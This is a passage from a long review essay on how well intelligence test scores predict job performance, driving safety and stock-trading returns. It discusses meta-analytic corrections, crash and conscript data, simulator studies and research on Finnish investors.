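With *U* = 1.5, the .36 rises to about .50. These two steps also produced the most widely quoted figure in the field, the .51 that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in a 1998 summary of hiring methods. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces that figure back to an observed correlation of .28. Nearly half of the .51 therefore comes from correction, mostly for range restriction.

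### Managers, sales staff and drivers

Hunter and Hunter reanalyzed Ghiselli's averages, which summarize thousands of studies from the first 60 years of the twentieth century. The table lists the nine job families in their order, from most to least mentally complex. Psychomotor ability means physical coordination and dexterity. The last column removes the correction for range restriction from the general mental ability figures, using Hunter's estimate that employees' scores were .67 times as spread out as the workforce's.

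| Job family | General mental ability | Psychomotor ability | General mental ability, without range correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | .53 | .26 | .39 |
| Clerk | .54 | .29 | .39 |
| Salesperson | .61 | .29 | .46 |
| Protective worker | .42 | .26 | .30 |
| Service worker | .48 | .27 | .34 |
| Trades and crafts worker | .46 | .34 | .33 |
| Elementary industrial worker | .37 | .40 | .26 |
| Vehicle operator | .28 | .44 | .19 |
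| Sales clerk | .27 | .17 | .18 |

The results for vehicle operators fit the argument about driving fairly well. Mental ability predicts their performance about half as strongly as it predicts managers', and coordination predicts performance better for them than for any other job family. Part of the .28 correlation with mental ability arises because brighter drivers tend to be somewhat better coordinated. When Hunter and Hunter compare drivers with equal coordination, those one standard deviation higher in mental ability perform only .14 standard deviations better, against .50 for managers. Extra mental ability still helps drivers somewhat, and the correlation is not near zero or negative in any job family.

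The figures for sales staff are harder to interpret. Salespeople have the highest correlation in the table, and sales clerks have the lowest. The high figure for salespeople is surprising because they have to work out what customers want, and cleverness might seem to get in the way of that. Perhaps intelligence helps them mainly to master complicated products, or perhaps it also helps them read customers. We can't tell which from a single rating of the whole job.

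Success in training, by contrast, had a correlation of about .55 with mental ability in every group of jobs, simple or complex. Brighter recruits seem to learn even a simple job faster, although they may end up doing it only slightly better.

### What makes a task complex

Gottfredson explains the ranking by the complexity of the information that workers have to process. To find out what makes a job complex, she analysed which demands tend to occur together across occupations. She found one main dimension, and the figures below show how strongly each demand correlates with it, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

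| Mental demand | Loading on complexity | Feature of the job | Loading on complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling information | .90 | Self-direction | .88 |
| Combining information | .88 | Lack of structure | .77 |
| Analysing information | .83 | Lack of supervision | .73 |
| Transcribing information | .51 | Variety and change | .41 |
| Remembering information | .40 | Repetitive activities | −.49 |
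| Recognizing information | .36 | | |

Complex jobs require people to produce something new from information, while simpler jobs mostly require them to recognize or reproduce it. Similarly, questions on tests of everyday literacy get harder when people have to combine more pieces of information, draw more distant inferences, ignore distractions or choose which calculation to do as well as doing it, but not when the words and sentences are longer.

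Gottfredson's best example is an unpaid task, managing diabetes with insulin. A person may have to choose each dose by considering the carbohydrate in the next meal, their current blood sugar and how active they expect to be. They do this every day with little training and nobody checking. People who can manage only the two lowest levels of a five-level literacy scale get 50 to 90 percent of the higher-level tasks wrong.

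By these criteria, routine driving is fairly simple, because drivers mostly recognize familiar situations and repeat practised responses, although they usually work unsupervised. Investment research is near the complex end because it is mostly compiling and analysing. Guessing what other people like could be at either end, depending on whether the guesser has to reason about strangers or can recognize a familiar taste.

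Gottfredson's analysis of occupations shows which demands occur together, but not whether brighter people meet them better. The correlations between test scores and job performance measure that, and they fit her account only roughly. They are higher for salespeople and clerks than for managers, and higher for service workers than for protective workers such as police officers. A job's complexity also depends partly on who does it. Gottfredson describes how managers give harder assignments to brighter staff while easy tasks go to less able ones, so that over time an occupation comes to match the people in it.

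### The downward revision

Sackett and colleagues argue that Hunter and many later researchers, including themselves, corrected far too much for range restriction. How much correction a study needs depends on how the employer chose the staff. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants. But most studies test existing staff whom the employer chose in some other way, such as by interview. If interview results correlate .5 with test scores, hiring the top half by interview reduces the spread of test scores only to 92%, and hiring the top twentieth only to 89%.

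Hunter's estimate of .51 came from a US government programme that tested workers with a standard set of aptitude tests. About 80% of its studies tested current employees, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. Hunter nevertheless estimated that the spread of scores among workers was only 67% of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues consider this implausible, because nearly every employer would have had to hire very selectively on something almost identical to the test. In 264 later studies from the same programme, the figure was 94%. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction for the narrower spread, combined the programme's results with European and British studies, and got .31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, ranked first among hiring methods, at .42.

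Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter's estimate came from real data. The test manual gives the spread of scores in each sample, and they argue that if it is narrower than in the workforce, a correction is necessary whatever the cause. The spread can narrow because of employers' hiring choices, but also because firms dismiss their worst workers and promote their best, or because the strongest candidates turn the job down. Ones and Viswesvaran add that .51 was an estimate for jobs of medium complexity, while .31 covers all jobs.

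They are right that some correction is needed, but it should probably be smaller than Hunter's. If the spread of ability within a job were only 67% of the spread across the whole workforce, differences between jobs would have to account for about 55% of the variance in ability. *More than general intelligence* puts that share at more than 20%. If it were exactly 20%, the spread within an occupation would be 89% of the workforce's, and correcting for that would raise .31 only to .34. Sackett and colleagues also get .34 when they assume the most range restriction they find plausible for a typical study. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because staff at a single workplace may be more alike than people across their whole occupation.

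Estimates from newer data are even lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds an observed correlation of .16 and a corrected correlation of .22. Progress Focused's *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024) reports that Steel and Fariborzi put the correlation as low as .16.

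Nobody has established why the newer estimates are lower. Sackett and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: there are fewer manufacturing jobs, and work now depends more on dealing with people. But if the manufacturing jobs were mostly simple, losing them should have raised the average. Ones and Viswesvaran think that modern work requires more reasoning. Commenting on an earlier version of the new data, they suspect that the sample of studies is skewed. Most psychologists considered the question settled by 2000, so the people still publishing may have been those with surprising results or a rival test to promote. The dispute continues, and Ones and Viswesvaran joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in defending the use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

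### Whether the ranking of jobs survives

The lower average does not by itself change the order of the jobs, because Hunter applied the same range correction to every job family. Removing the correction lowers all the figures but leaves managers and salespeople well above drivers and sales clerks.

Salgado and Moscoso (2019) provide a better check in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*. They went back to 467 technical reports from the government programme and analysed jobs of different complexity separately, with and without corrections. They also separated supervisors' ratings from records of what workers produced.

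| Complexity of job | Supervisors' ratings, observed | Supervisors' ratings, corrected | Production records, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | .28 | .50 | no studies |
| Medium | .27 | .44 | .21 |
| Low | .20 | .34 | .12 |

The gap between simple jobs and the rest appears in the uncorrected figures, and it is far too large to be due to chance, since the ratings cover nearly 12,000 workers in simple jobs and about 18,000 in medium-complexity ones. But the uncorrected figures for medium- and high-complexity jobs are almost the same, so the ranking of those two groups depends on the corrections.

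The production records are weaker support, both because only 357 workers in medium jobs had them and because the two figures move closer together, from .21 and .12 to .17 and .14, when Salgado and Moscoso combine the mental tests slightly differently.

Noisy ratings may hide some of the effect of complexity. Supervisors agree less about complex work, with a typical correlation between two raters of .48, compared with .60 for simple work. Correcting for this raises the observed correlation between test scores and ratings from .28 to .40 for complex jobs and from .20 to .26 for simple jobs. The ranking therefore still holds as a broad contrast between simple jobs and more complex ones. But all these figures come from twentieth-century studies, and the .22 for this century is an average over all kinds of jobs, so we can't tell from it whether the contrast is as large today.

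### Two workers one standard deviation apart

A correlation of .53 means that a manager who scores one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher than another will on average perform .53 standard deviations better. Suppose that supervisors rate managers and drivers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each job. A manager who scores 15 IQ points higher than another can expect a rating 5.3 points higher, compared with 2.8 points for a driver with the same advantage.

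Other differences between people often outweigh such an advantage. If ability and performance both follow a bell curve, the brighter manager outperforms the other about 67% of the time, and the brighter driver about 58% of the time. Without the range correction, the figures are 62% and 55%. Either way, an employer who hires hundreds of people would notice the benefit in both jobs, but someone comparing two colleagues could easily find that the less bright one performs better.

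The comparison also assumes that performance varies equally in both jobs. If the gap between good and bad managers is worth five times as much money as the gap between good and bad drivers, the same 15 IQ points are worth more than nine times as much in management, although the correlation is less than twice as large.

### Why a correlation may be low

Intelligence may be useful in a job even when test scores correlate weakly with performance. Nearly all the workers may already perform about as well as the job allows, the measure of performance may be poor, or the workers may be too similar in intelligence for its effect to show.

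Measuring performance over a longer period can make the measure much more reliable. Salgado and Moscoso cite research on workers without piece rates in which one week's output had a reliability of .55, compared with .97 for 30 weeks' output. Ratings may also reflect something other than skill. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* gives an average correlation between mental ability and performance of .49 when researchers had workers carry out job tasks in a hands-on test, but .27 when supervisors rated them. Both figures allow for unreliability, so random error in the ratings cannot explain the gap. Supervisors may overlook skill, or may reward things that a hands-on test leaves out, such as punctuality and getting on with colleagues. Hands-on tests also show what people can do when they are trying, which may be better than their usual work.

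Selection can lower the correlation between test scores and job performance even when the range of ability stays wide. An employer may hire a less able applicant who has excellent references and a brilliant one whose references are poor. Among those hired, the more able people then tend to be weaker in other ways, and the brightest may perform no better than the rest, even though ability could still have helped each of them.

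Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) studied 31 military occupations and found that the correlation between general intelligence and performance hardly changed with experience, so practice did not remove the advantage of the brighter workers.

Vehicle operators' coordination has a correlation of .44 with their job ratings. It would not predict the ratings if they were mostly noise, or if the drivers were all nearly perfect at the job, so neither possibility explains why the correlation for IQ is only .19. Selection is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The drivers' IQs would need a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 15 for range restriction alone to reduce a correlation of .39, the figure for managers, to .19.

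The most likely explanation is that mental ability really matters less to how well people do this job, at least as their supervisors judge it. A supervisor who rarely rides along may judge drivers by punctuality, paperwork and the state of the vehicle, so a driver's rating may have little to do with their crash record.

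## Driving: crash records, simulators and road tests

Crash records measure safe driving more directly than supervisors' ratings do, but crashes are rare, so researchers either follow huge groups of people for decades or measure something more common, such as mistakes in a simulator. The largest studies find that people with lower intelligence test scores die or get hurt on the road more often. Researchers have found it much harder to show that this is because brighter people drive better.

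### A million Swedish conscripts

Swedish law used to require nearly all young men to attend an examination for military service, where they took written tests of verbal, logical, spatial and technical ability. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2009), in *IQ in Early Adulthood, Socioeconomic Position, and Unintentional Injury Mortality*, followed 1,116,442 men who had taken the tests at about 18, for an average of 22.6 years. They divided the men into four groups by IQ. Men in the lowest group died from road injuries at 2.17 times the rate of men in the highest (hazard ratio 2.17, 95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.47), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

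Hospital records for 1,109,475 conscripts of the same generation, covering an average of 24 years, also include the many accidents that men survived. The two columns of ratios in the table below are based on different gaps in IQ, so only the order of the accidents can be compared between them.

| Type of accident | Deaths: lowest IQ group compared with highest | Hospital admissions: each 15 points of lower IQ |
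|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 5.82 | 1.53 |
| Fire | 4.39 | 1.36 |
| Falls | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| Drowning | 3.16 | no clear relation |
| Road | 2.17 | 1.25 |

Road injury has the weakest relation to IQ of the five when measured by deaths, which fits the idea that nearly everyone can learn to drive well enough. But in the hospital records, road accidents are more strongly related to IQ than falls and drowning are, so the evidence doesn't establish that intelligence matters unusually little on the road.

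The ratio of 1.25 compounds, so for men two standard deviations apart it becomes 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. A man with an IQ of 85 therefore has a 56% higher rate of admission for road accidents than a man with an IQ of 115. If the ratio is the same throughout the range, and the average man's rate is 100, the rates at IQs of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 are about 156, 125, 100, 80 and 64. Each extra 15 points prevents fewer admissions than the last (31, then 25, 20 and 16), so the benefit shrinks gradually. If the benefit plateaued early, the rate would stop falling somewhere around average intelligence.

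Admissions fell step by step across the full range of scores, which is evidence against such a plateau. Batty and colleagues also report a highly significant trend in deaths, but this is weaker evidence, because a trend can be significant even if the lowest group accounts for nearly all of it. We can't infer much about exceptionally intelligent people from either result, because the army's scale stops at two standard deviations above average.

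The ratios also don't measure how common these deaths are. *IQ in early adulthood and mortality by middle age* (2009) reports 14,498 deaths from all causes among more than a million conscripts over an average of 20 years. Less than 1.5% of the men died, and only some of those deaths were on the road. Even a doubled risk of dying on the road therefore changes one man's chance of survival very little, although it can mean many more deaths across a country.

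### Australia and Britain

*Intelligence and behaviour and motor vehicle accident mortality* compares Australian conscripts of the Vietnam era who died in motor vehicle accidents with a random sample of survivors. The risk of dying was higher among men with lower scores on the army's intelligence test, less education, lower-status jobs or a juvenile record, and among men who had gone absent without leave. When the researchers analysed these factors together, the most important were intelligence and either low education or a record of offences. Going absent without leave is not a measure of driving skill, so some of these deaths may reflect a general readiness to take risks or break rules.

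The results differ in the 1970 British cohort, whose savings and debts were discussed earlier. *Childhood mental ability in relation to cause-specific accidents in adulthood* (2007) covers 8,172 of its members, who reported at age 30 what accidents they had had since they were 16. Women with higher childhood scores were more likely to report an accident in a vehicle. The study reports no such link for men. Adjusting for social position weakened or removed several of the links between women's scores and different kinds of accident, leaving only those for sports accidents and accidents of an unspecified kind.

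This is poor evidence that intelligence makes women worse drivers. An accident "in a vehicle" may have happened to a passenger, and some people remember or report minor accidents more readily than others. The brighter women may also have driven more. For people at the wheel,

crashes per person = miles driven × crashes per mile

Suppose brighter women drive 30% more miles than other women and have 15% fewer crashes per mile. They would have about 10% more crashes each (1.30 × 0.85 = 1.105), even though they are safer drivers.

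### Miles, drink, cars and jobs

The Swedish researchers linked the army's test results to censuses and to registers of families, hospital stays and deaths. These records don't show how far each man drove, so the Swedish ratios may understate or overstate how much safer brighter men were per mile, depending on whether they drove more or less than others.

Road injuries also include those of people who were not driving, and the difference between groups may be much larger for pedestrians than for drivers. *Driver Behavior* (1991), a textbook chapter on traffic safety, repeats an estimate from British data that an unskilled manual worker was four and a half times as likely as a self-employed professional to die in a motor vehicle accident, but sixteen times as likely to die while walking. These figures compare social classes, not levels of intelligence, but a similar pattern across IQ groups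 could distort the Swedish comparison. Suppose that 10% of road deaths in the highest IQ group were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths were 12.7 times as common in the lowest group, the overall ratio would be 2.17 even if drivers in the two groups died at the same rate. This is an extreme case, but a milder version would still exaggerate the difference between drivers.

Alcohol could explain some of the gap too. In *Smart people live longer*, from Maclean's, Batty says that people with higher scores are less likely to drink heavily. The especially large ratio for poisoning fits this explanation, since accidental poisoning among adults often involves drink or drugs. If brighter people avoid driving after drinking because they understand the danger better, intelligence saves lives by improving their decisions about when to drive, and they may be no better than anyone else at handling a car.

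Cars and jobs are less promising explanations. Richer men can afford cars that protect them better, and some jobs involve more driving than others. TRL, a British transport research organization, found that drivers' speeds varied with their occupation and engine size, even after allowing for age, annual mileage and how often they drove. But when Batty and colleagues adjusted for social position, including the occupations of the men and their parents, the relation between IQ and injury deaths hardly changed. When they adjusted for IQ instead, they found that it accounted for 19% to 86% of the relation between social disadvantage and injury deaths. However, occupation is only a rough guide to what car someone drives, and a worse guide to how far they drive or how much they drink.

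In the hospital data, each 15 points of lower IQ went with 1.20 times the rate of admission for complications of medical care, even after adjustment for other differences between the men. Medical staff provide that care, so the patients' own skill at avoiding accidents can't explain much of this. More likely, men with lower scores were in worse health and needed more treatment. Health and circumstances might also explain a good part of the 1.25 ratio for road accidents.

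Gottfredson, in *Innovation, Fatal Accidents, and the Evolution of General Intelligence*, gives intelligence itself a much larger role. She argues that preventing accidents is mentally demanding because they are so varied and depend so much on chance. Since most hazards rarely kill, people tend not to notice how dangerous they are. She suggests that fatal accidents helped human intelligence to evolve. On this theory, inventions such as fire and weapons lowered death rates overall but created new hazards, which killed the less intelligent more often. But she also describes driving as a specialized skill that people acquire by practising the right combination of abilities. A person of average intelligence could thus operate a car as well as a brilliant person but be worse at foreseeing what might go wrong.

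The Swedish results fit her theory in one respect, because men with lower IQs died more often from several different kinds of accident. But heavy drinking would produce a similar pattern, since it makes people more likely to fall, drown, start a fire or crash.

### Simulators and road tests

Simulators avoid several of these problems, because everyone drives sober, in the same car and over the same distance. Tapia and Duñabeitia (2023), in *Driving safety*, gave 66 university students in Madrid a set of computerized mental tests and had them drive a 4-kilometre simulated route under two conditions. One was a sunny day with light traffic. The other had rain, poor visibility, heavier traffic and drivers who braked unexpectedly or changed lanes without signalling. The researchers counted infractions ranging from not signalling to colliding with something.

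On the sunny day, none of the scores had a statistically significant relationship with infractions. In the rain and heavy traffic, students with higher overall scores committed significantly fewer infractions. These results suggest but don't establish that mental ability helps only when driving is hard.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The result for the sunny day only just missed significance (*p* = .061). Among the men, each additional standardized point on the mental tests went with about 9 fewer infractions in the easy condition and 17 fewer in the hard one. But students averaged 18 infractions in the easy condition and 36 in the hard one, so both reductions were about half the average. A group of 66 is too small to tell whether ability matters more in bad weather or whether there are just more mistakes to avoid.

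The result also differed by sex. In the hard condition, the 39 men tended to commit fewer infractions the higher they scored, but the 27 women showed no clear relation. The estimate for women was very imprecise, ranging from 10 fewer infractions per point to 23 more.

When Tapia and Duñabeitia looked at separate abilities, memory and coordination predicted infractions in the hard condition, while attention, perception and reasoning did not. This fits the earlier finding that coordination predicts vehicle operators' job ratings better than general mental ability does. But the group was small and the five abilities overlap, so different abilities might have predicted infractions in a slightly different set of students.

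Other studies suggest that visual and spatial skills also matter. Tapia and Duñabeitia cite research in which people who were better at perceiving motion in three dimensions braked sooner, and people who were better at telling speeds apart were better at spotting hazards. They also cite research in which tests of visual attention predicted how well older people drove on real roads. *Assessing Psychological Fitness to Drive for Intoxicated Drivers* mentions a systematic review that found attention, executive functions, memory, perception and coordination to be the most important abilities for driving. Executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses, overlap with what intelligence tests measure. The other abilities are mostly more specific, so a highly intelligent person could easily be average at several of them.

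**Older drivers.** Studies of older people can show what happens when mental ability falls unusually low. *General Cognitive Impairment as a Risk Factor for Motor Vehicle Collision Involvement* followed 2,000 Alabama drivers aged 70 and over for three years. The drivers took the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief screening test for mental impairment that most healthy adults find easy. Those who scored below 24 out of 30 crashed at 2.33 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for age and visual processing speed reduced this ratio to 1.26 (confidence interval 0.65 to 2.44), so much of the extra risk may come from slower visual processing and other effects of age. Drivers whose scores had fallen most over one year were also 1.64 times as likely to have an at-fault crash as those whose scores had not fallen.

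*Relationship between Areas of Cognitive Functioning on the Mini-Mental State Examination* looks at the parts of the same test separately in about 2,000 drivers aged 70 to 92. Drivers who had trouble saying where they were crashed at about six times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.90 to 19.86). Only 0.2% of the group, about four people, had this difficulty, so the estimate must rest on a handful of crashes.

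Simulator studies of older drivers also have very few participants. In *Verbal Learning as a predictor of risks of accidents in elderly drivers*, only 7 of the 34 participants counted as high-risk. They did worse than the others at learning lists of words, but scored almost the same on a broad test of mental function. *Explaining the Association between Driver’s Age and the Risk* attributes the extra risk of causing a crash in old age mainly to declining driving ability, which can result from failing eyesight or medicines as well as mental decline. At most, these studies show that driving requires some minimum level of mental ability.

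### What a driver can do and what a driver does

Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, distinguishes driver performance, what a driver can do, from driver behaviour, what the driver chooses to do. Reaction time and the ability to control a car at speed are part of performance, while the choice of speed is part of behaviour. Simulators and test tracks measure performance well but reveal much less about how people drive when they aren't being observed.

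The distinction matters because drivers set the difficulty of their own task. Someone who becomes more skilled can use the extra skill to be safer, or to drive faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone. Evans compares this with antilock brakes, which performed very well on test tracks but did not make drivers safer overall, and were associated with a large increase in rollover risk.

Racing drivers provide a good test of whether skill at handling a car prevents crashes, since few people handle one better. *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) compared holders of national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America with other drivers of the same age and sex in Florida, New York and Texas. In every state the racing drivers had more crashes on ordinary roads. They also had more speeding, other moving and non-moving violations.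 The results cast considerable doubt on the "Master Driver's License" that the US government was considering at the time, with privileges for highly skilled drivers.

The racing drivers said they drove further than the comparison group, but Evans reports that this did not explain the whole difference. Nobody can tell from the records whether skill made the racers take more risks or whether risk-takers are drawn to racing. The non-moving violations slightly favour the second explanation, because driving skill should not affect whether someone parks illegally.

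Heesch and Ng (2017) found a smaller difference in a newer survey, *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions*. They compared 3,050 Australians who took part in motor sport, nearly all of them as drivers, with ordinary drivers from an online survey panel and a motoring club. Among people who drove less than 10,000 kilometres a year, and among those who drove at least 20,000, motor sport participants were neither more nor less likely than either group to have had a collision in the previous five years. Among those who drove distances in between, motor sport participants were more likely to have had a collision than the panel members, but not more likely than the club members. The survey relied on people's own reports, and motor sport and motoring organizations paid for it. Even so, it gives no sign that racing skill makes people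 safer on the road.

A small change in speed can cancel a large advantage in ability. Evans describes Swedish research on roads where the speed limit had changed, which fits the formula

new crash rate ÷ old crash rate = (new average speed ÷ old average speed)^*P*

where *P* is 2 for all crashes, 3 for crashes causing serious injury and 4 for fatal crashes. When the United States lowered its speed limits in 1974, average speeds on rural interstate highways fell from 63.4 to 57.6 miles per hour. The formula predicts a 32% fall in the death rate, and the actual fall was 34%.

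Suppose a driver with 15 extra IQ points would have 1.25 times fewer serious injuries than another driver at the same speed. With *P* = 3, driving about 8% faster, such as at 97 kilometres per hour instead of 90, would cancel that advantage. The formula describes average speeds on whole roads, but studies of individual cars find that risk rises even more steeply with speed. In Adelaide, among drivers who had drunk no alcohol, the risk of a crash that sent someone to hospital roughly doubled with every 5 kilometres per hour above the 60 limit.

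Racing skill differs from intelligence, however, which may help a driver choose a safe speed as well as handle the car. Evans quotes a sea captain's remark that a superior seaman uses judgement to stay out of situations that would require superior skill. Intelligence could save lives by improving this kind of judgement, even if it did nothing for a driver's reactions.

Much of how people choose to drive seems to depend on age and temperament, though. *Driver Behavior* reports that drivers aged 40 have about one-sixth as many severe crashes per mile as drivers aged 20, although the younger drivers see better and react faster. At a ratio of 1.25 for every 15 IQ points, matching this would take a difference of about 120 points. In *Association of personality traits and traffic accident involvement*, 393 Iranian drivers who had been in accidents causing injury scored about half a standard deviation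 lower on conscientiousness than 269 who had not, and about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower on agreeableness. They also scored much higher on neuroticism, but they took the test after their accidents, which may have made them more anxious.

*Evidence Based Review of Fitness-to-Drive and Return-to-Driving Following Traumatic Brain Injury* describes similar findings in people with brain injuries. In one study of people with mild injuries, mental processing speed did not predict self-reported crashes. Another study linked a risky driving style to more accidents and violations. This evidence is inconclusive, according to the review.

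### Why the studies disagree

Evans wrote in 2004 of a "conspicuous absence of convincing evidence" linking crash risk to measures of performance in drivers who are not old. The Swedish results seem to contradict this, but most studies of drivers are far too small to detect a relation of the size found in Sweden.

*Driver Behavior* explains the difficulty using an average of one crash every ten years. If crashes happen at random, a driver with twice the average risk still has a 25% chance of going seven years without one, while a driver with half the average risk has a 30% chance of having at least one. If the crash rate rose by a factor of 1.25 for every 15-point drop in IQ, and drivers were otherwise identical, 58% of drivers with an IQ of 85 would crash at least once in seven years, compared with 43% of those with an IQ of 115. But over three years, the correlation between IQ and the number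 of crashes would be only about −0.12. Researchers would need about 500 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more in practice, because real drivers also differ in mileage, age and temperament.

The studies also measure different things. The Swedish ratios cover everything that leads to death or injury on the road, including drinking, speeding and walking home in the dark. Simulators leave out most of these, and the British survey counts minor accidents that would never appear in hospital records. Intelligence could therefore be clearly related to deaths, weakly related to handling a car and unrelated to minor accidents.

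Professional drivers who follow a timetable offer a fairer comparison, because they have less freedom to use extra skill to drive faster and tend to drive similar vehicles over similar distances. If Evans is right, the more able drivers among them should have fewer crashes. *Driver Behavior* describes three studies of such drivers. In Helsinki, the crash rates of bus and tram drivers were strongly correlated with their results on performance tests. In Calgary, bus drivers who were better at processing information in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. A study of British bus drivers found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. These studies suggest that mental ability helps with driving, but none compared drivers by IQ, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from general intelligence.

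## Investors' records and famous failures

Researchers can match Finnish investors' intelligence test scores to full records of their share trades, whereas studies of drivers rarely have both test scores and full driving records. The Finnish army tests nearly every young man, and a central registry records every household's share trades. *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009) combined tests from 1982 to 2001 with trades from January 1995 to November 2002.

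Their data cover 87,914 men who traded at least once. Most had taken the test at 19 or 20, about ten years before the trades, so success in the market can't have raised their scores. The test has 120 questions on mathematics, verbal ability and logical reasoning, and the army converts the results to a scale from 1 to 9. About 4% of men score 9, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 126 or more. Since few low scorers owned shares, the researchers combined scores of 1 to 4 into a single below-average group.

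These men were mostly small investors. The median man held €2,808 in shares and made five trades in nearly eight years.

### What the top scorers bought

For each of about 2,000 trading days, Grinblatt and colleagues compared the returns on shares that men with different scores had bought earlier. They adjusted for each man's wealth, age and past trading, and for features of the shares that help predict returns, such as company size and recent price changes. They then averaged the daily differences. The table compares purchases by men who scored 9 with purchases by the below-average group.

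| Time since purchase | Top group's average advantage in one day |
|---|---|
| Same day, from purchase to close | 0.15% |
| One trading day | 0.045% |
| Two trading days | 0.044% |
| 22 to 63 trading days | about 0.005%, not statistically significant |

The 0.044% a day adds up to about 11% over a year of about 250 trading days. For purchases up to a month old, the advantage grew with every step above the average score and was largest for the top 4%, so the benefit of intelligence shows no sign of levelling off within the range the test can measure. The advantage came from high scorers choosing unusually well rather than from low scorers choosing unusually badly.

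Sales predicted later returns much less well than purchases did. After the first day or so, the shares that top scorers sold did about as well as those that below-average scorers sold. One possible reason is that anyone with money can buy a share they expect to rise, but profiting from an expected fall is harder for someone who doesn't already own the share.

The top scorers among these men made more trades than the below-average group, 32 on average compared with 19. But they had larger portfolios, and they replaced a slightly smaller part of them each month (6.5% compared with 7.0%). These results don't support Gladstone and Barrett's idea that very able people might grow overconfident and trade too much.

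Nobody knows how the top scorers chose so well. They may have analysed public information better, or they may have heard news early from friends and colleagues. Their advantage faded within a month, which fits the second explanation, since private news usually becomes public. But the gains did not cluster around earnings announcements, and prices can also adjust because other traders notice what well-informed people are buying. If the top scorers did have better-connected friends, intelligence would still have raised their returns, but through those connections rather than through better judgement of companies.

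### Why nobody earned an extra 11%

A hypothetical investor would earn the 11% by holding each day only the shares that top scorers had bought two days earlier, and paying no trading costs. In Helsinki, the gap between the buying and selling price averaged 0.97% when investors placed market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Buying a share and selling it the next day would have cost about 22 times the daily advantage of 0.044%.

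The top scorers traded about once a year. The advantage of a purchase fades within a month, so Grinblatt and colleagues estimate that a typical clever buyer gained about 0.5% a year over a below-average one. The median top scorer had €3,510 in shares, so he would have gained about €18 a year even if he had put all of it into the new purchase.

The journal version of the study, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012), has a different main comparison. According to CBS News' *Being smarter means a better investing experience*, the portfolios of investors with high IQ scores earned 2.2% a year more than those of low scorers, or 4.9% more when the timing of their investments is included.

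*IQ and Stock Market Trading* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011), a draft from the year before, has the same two figures and shows how the researchers got them. The 2.2% is the difference in annual returns on everything each group held, not just recent purchases. Top scorers earned an average of 14.84% a year and below-average scorers about 12.6%. Differences in risk are unlikely to explain the gap, but the gap just missed statistical significance (*p* = .076).

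The 4.9% gap is weighted toward days when more members of a group owned shares, so a group that buys heavily before a crash does worse. The gap is statistically significant (*p* = .01), but the boom and crash in technology shares around 2000 probably accounts for much of it. Until the second half of 1999, men with above-average scores were buying into technology shares in large numbers. Below-average scorers then led the buying through most of 2000 and 2001, as prices collapsed. The gap might have been much smaller over a different eight-year period without a bubble.

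The top scorers did better than below-average amateurs, but whether they beat the market depends on the index used. During the period, the main Helsinki index returned an average of 24.6% a year, mostly because of the phone maker Nokia, and the top scorers fell far behind it. They did beat a version of the index that limited each company to 10%, which returned 12.4%. Earlier research on some of the same data found that Finnish households did worse than foreign investors and financial institutions, so even the cleverest amateurs may have been losing to professionals.

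### Gains that need a loser and gains that don't

Intelligence can make an investor richer in at least four ways. It can lead them to own shares in the first place, help them avoid well-known mistakes, improve their choice of shares and lower the cost of each trade. They can gain from owning shares, and from avoiding many of those mistakes, without doing better than other investors.

**Joining the market.** Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009), in *IQ and Stock Market Participation*, studied 158,044 men in and around Helsinki at the end of 2000. Only 8% of those with the lowest IQ score owned shares, compared with 41% of those with the highest, and the percentage rose with each step in score. Differences in wealth, income, education and other circumstances accounted for about three-fifths of the 26-percentage-point gap between the second-lowest and second-highest scores. Scores still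 mattered among the most affluent 10% of men, who could easily afford the cost of investing. They also helped to predict which of two brothers would own shares, so family background can't be the whole explanation.

Staying out of the stock market may be less of a mistake for people with low IQ scores than it looks. Handley (2012), in *IQ and Stock Market Participation (Digest Summary)*, says that low scorers who do invest earn less for the risk they take, and that this may be a better explanation than costs alone for why low scorers stay out. Someone who would choose shares badly has less to gain from investing, but could still do well with a cheap fund that holds the whole market.

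**Avoiding mistakes.** Many investors sell shares that have gained and hold on to those that have lost, a habit called the disposition effect. In the 2011 draft, Grinblatt and colleagues estimate its size from more than 1.2 million decisions to sell or keep a share. Suppose a man has to sell one of two shares, one of which has lost more than 30% of its value, and would be equally likely to sell either if not for that loss. He has a 20% chance of selling the losing share if he has the lowest test score, and a 29% chance if he has the highest. Holding on to losing shares was costly because Finnish investors could deduct losses from their taxable gains without limit, so selling would have saved them tax without taking money from other traders. High scorers were also more likely to sell big losers in December, before the tax year ended.

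High scorers also spread their money over more companies, which reduces risk at little cost. Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2012), in *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice*, found that high scorers were less likely to own actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, and preferred the funds with the lowest fees within each type. One sensible way to use intelligence in investing is to recognise when an attempt to beat the market isn't worth paying for.

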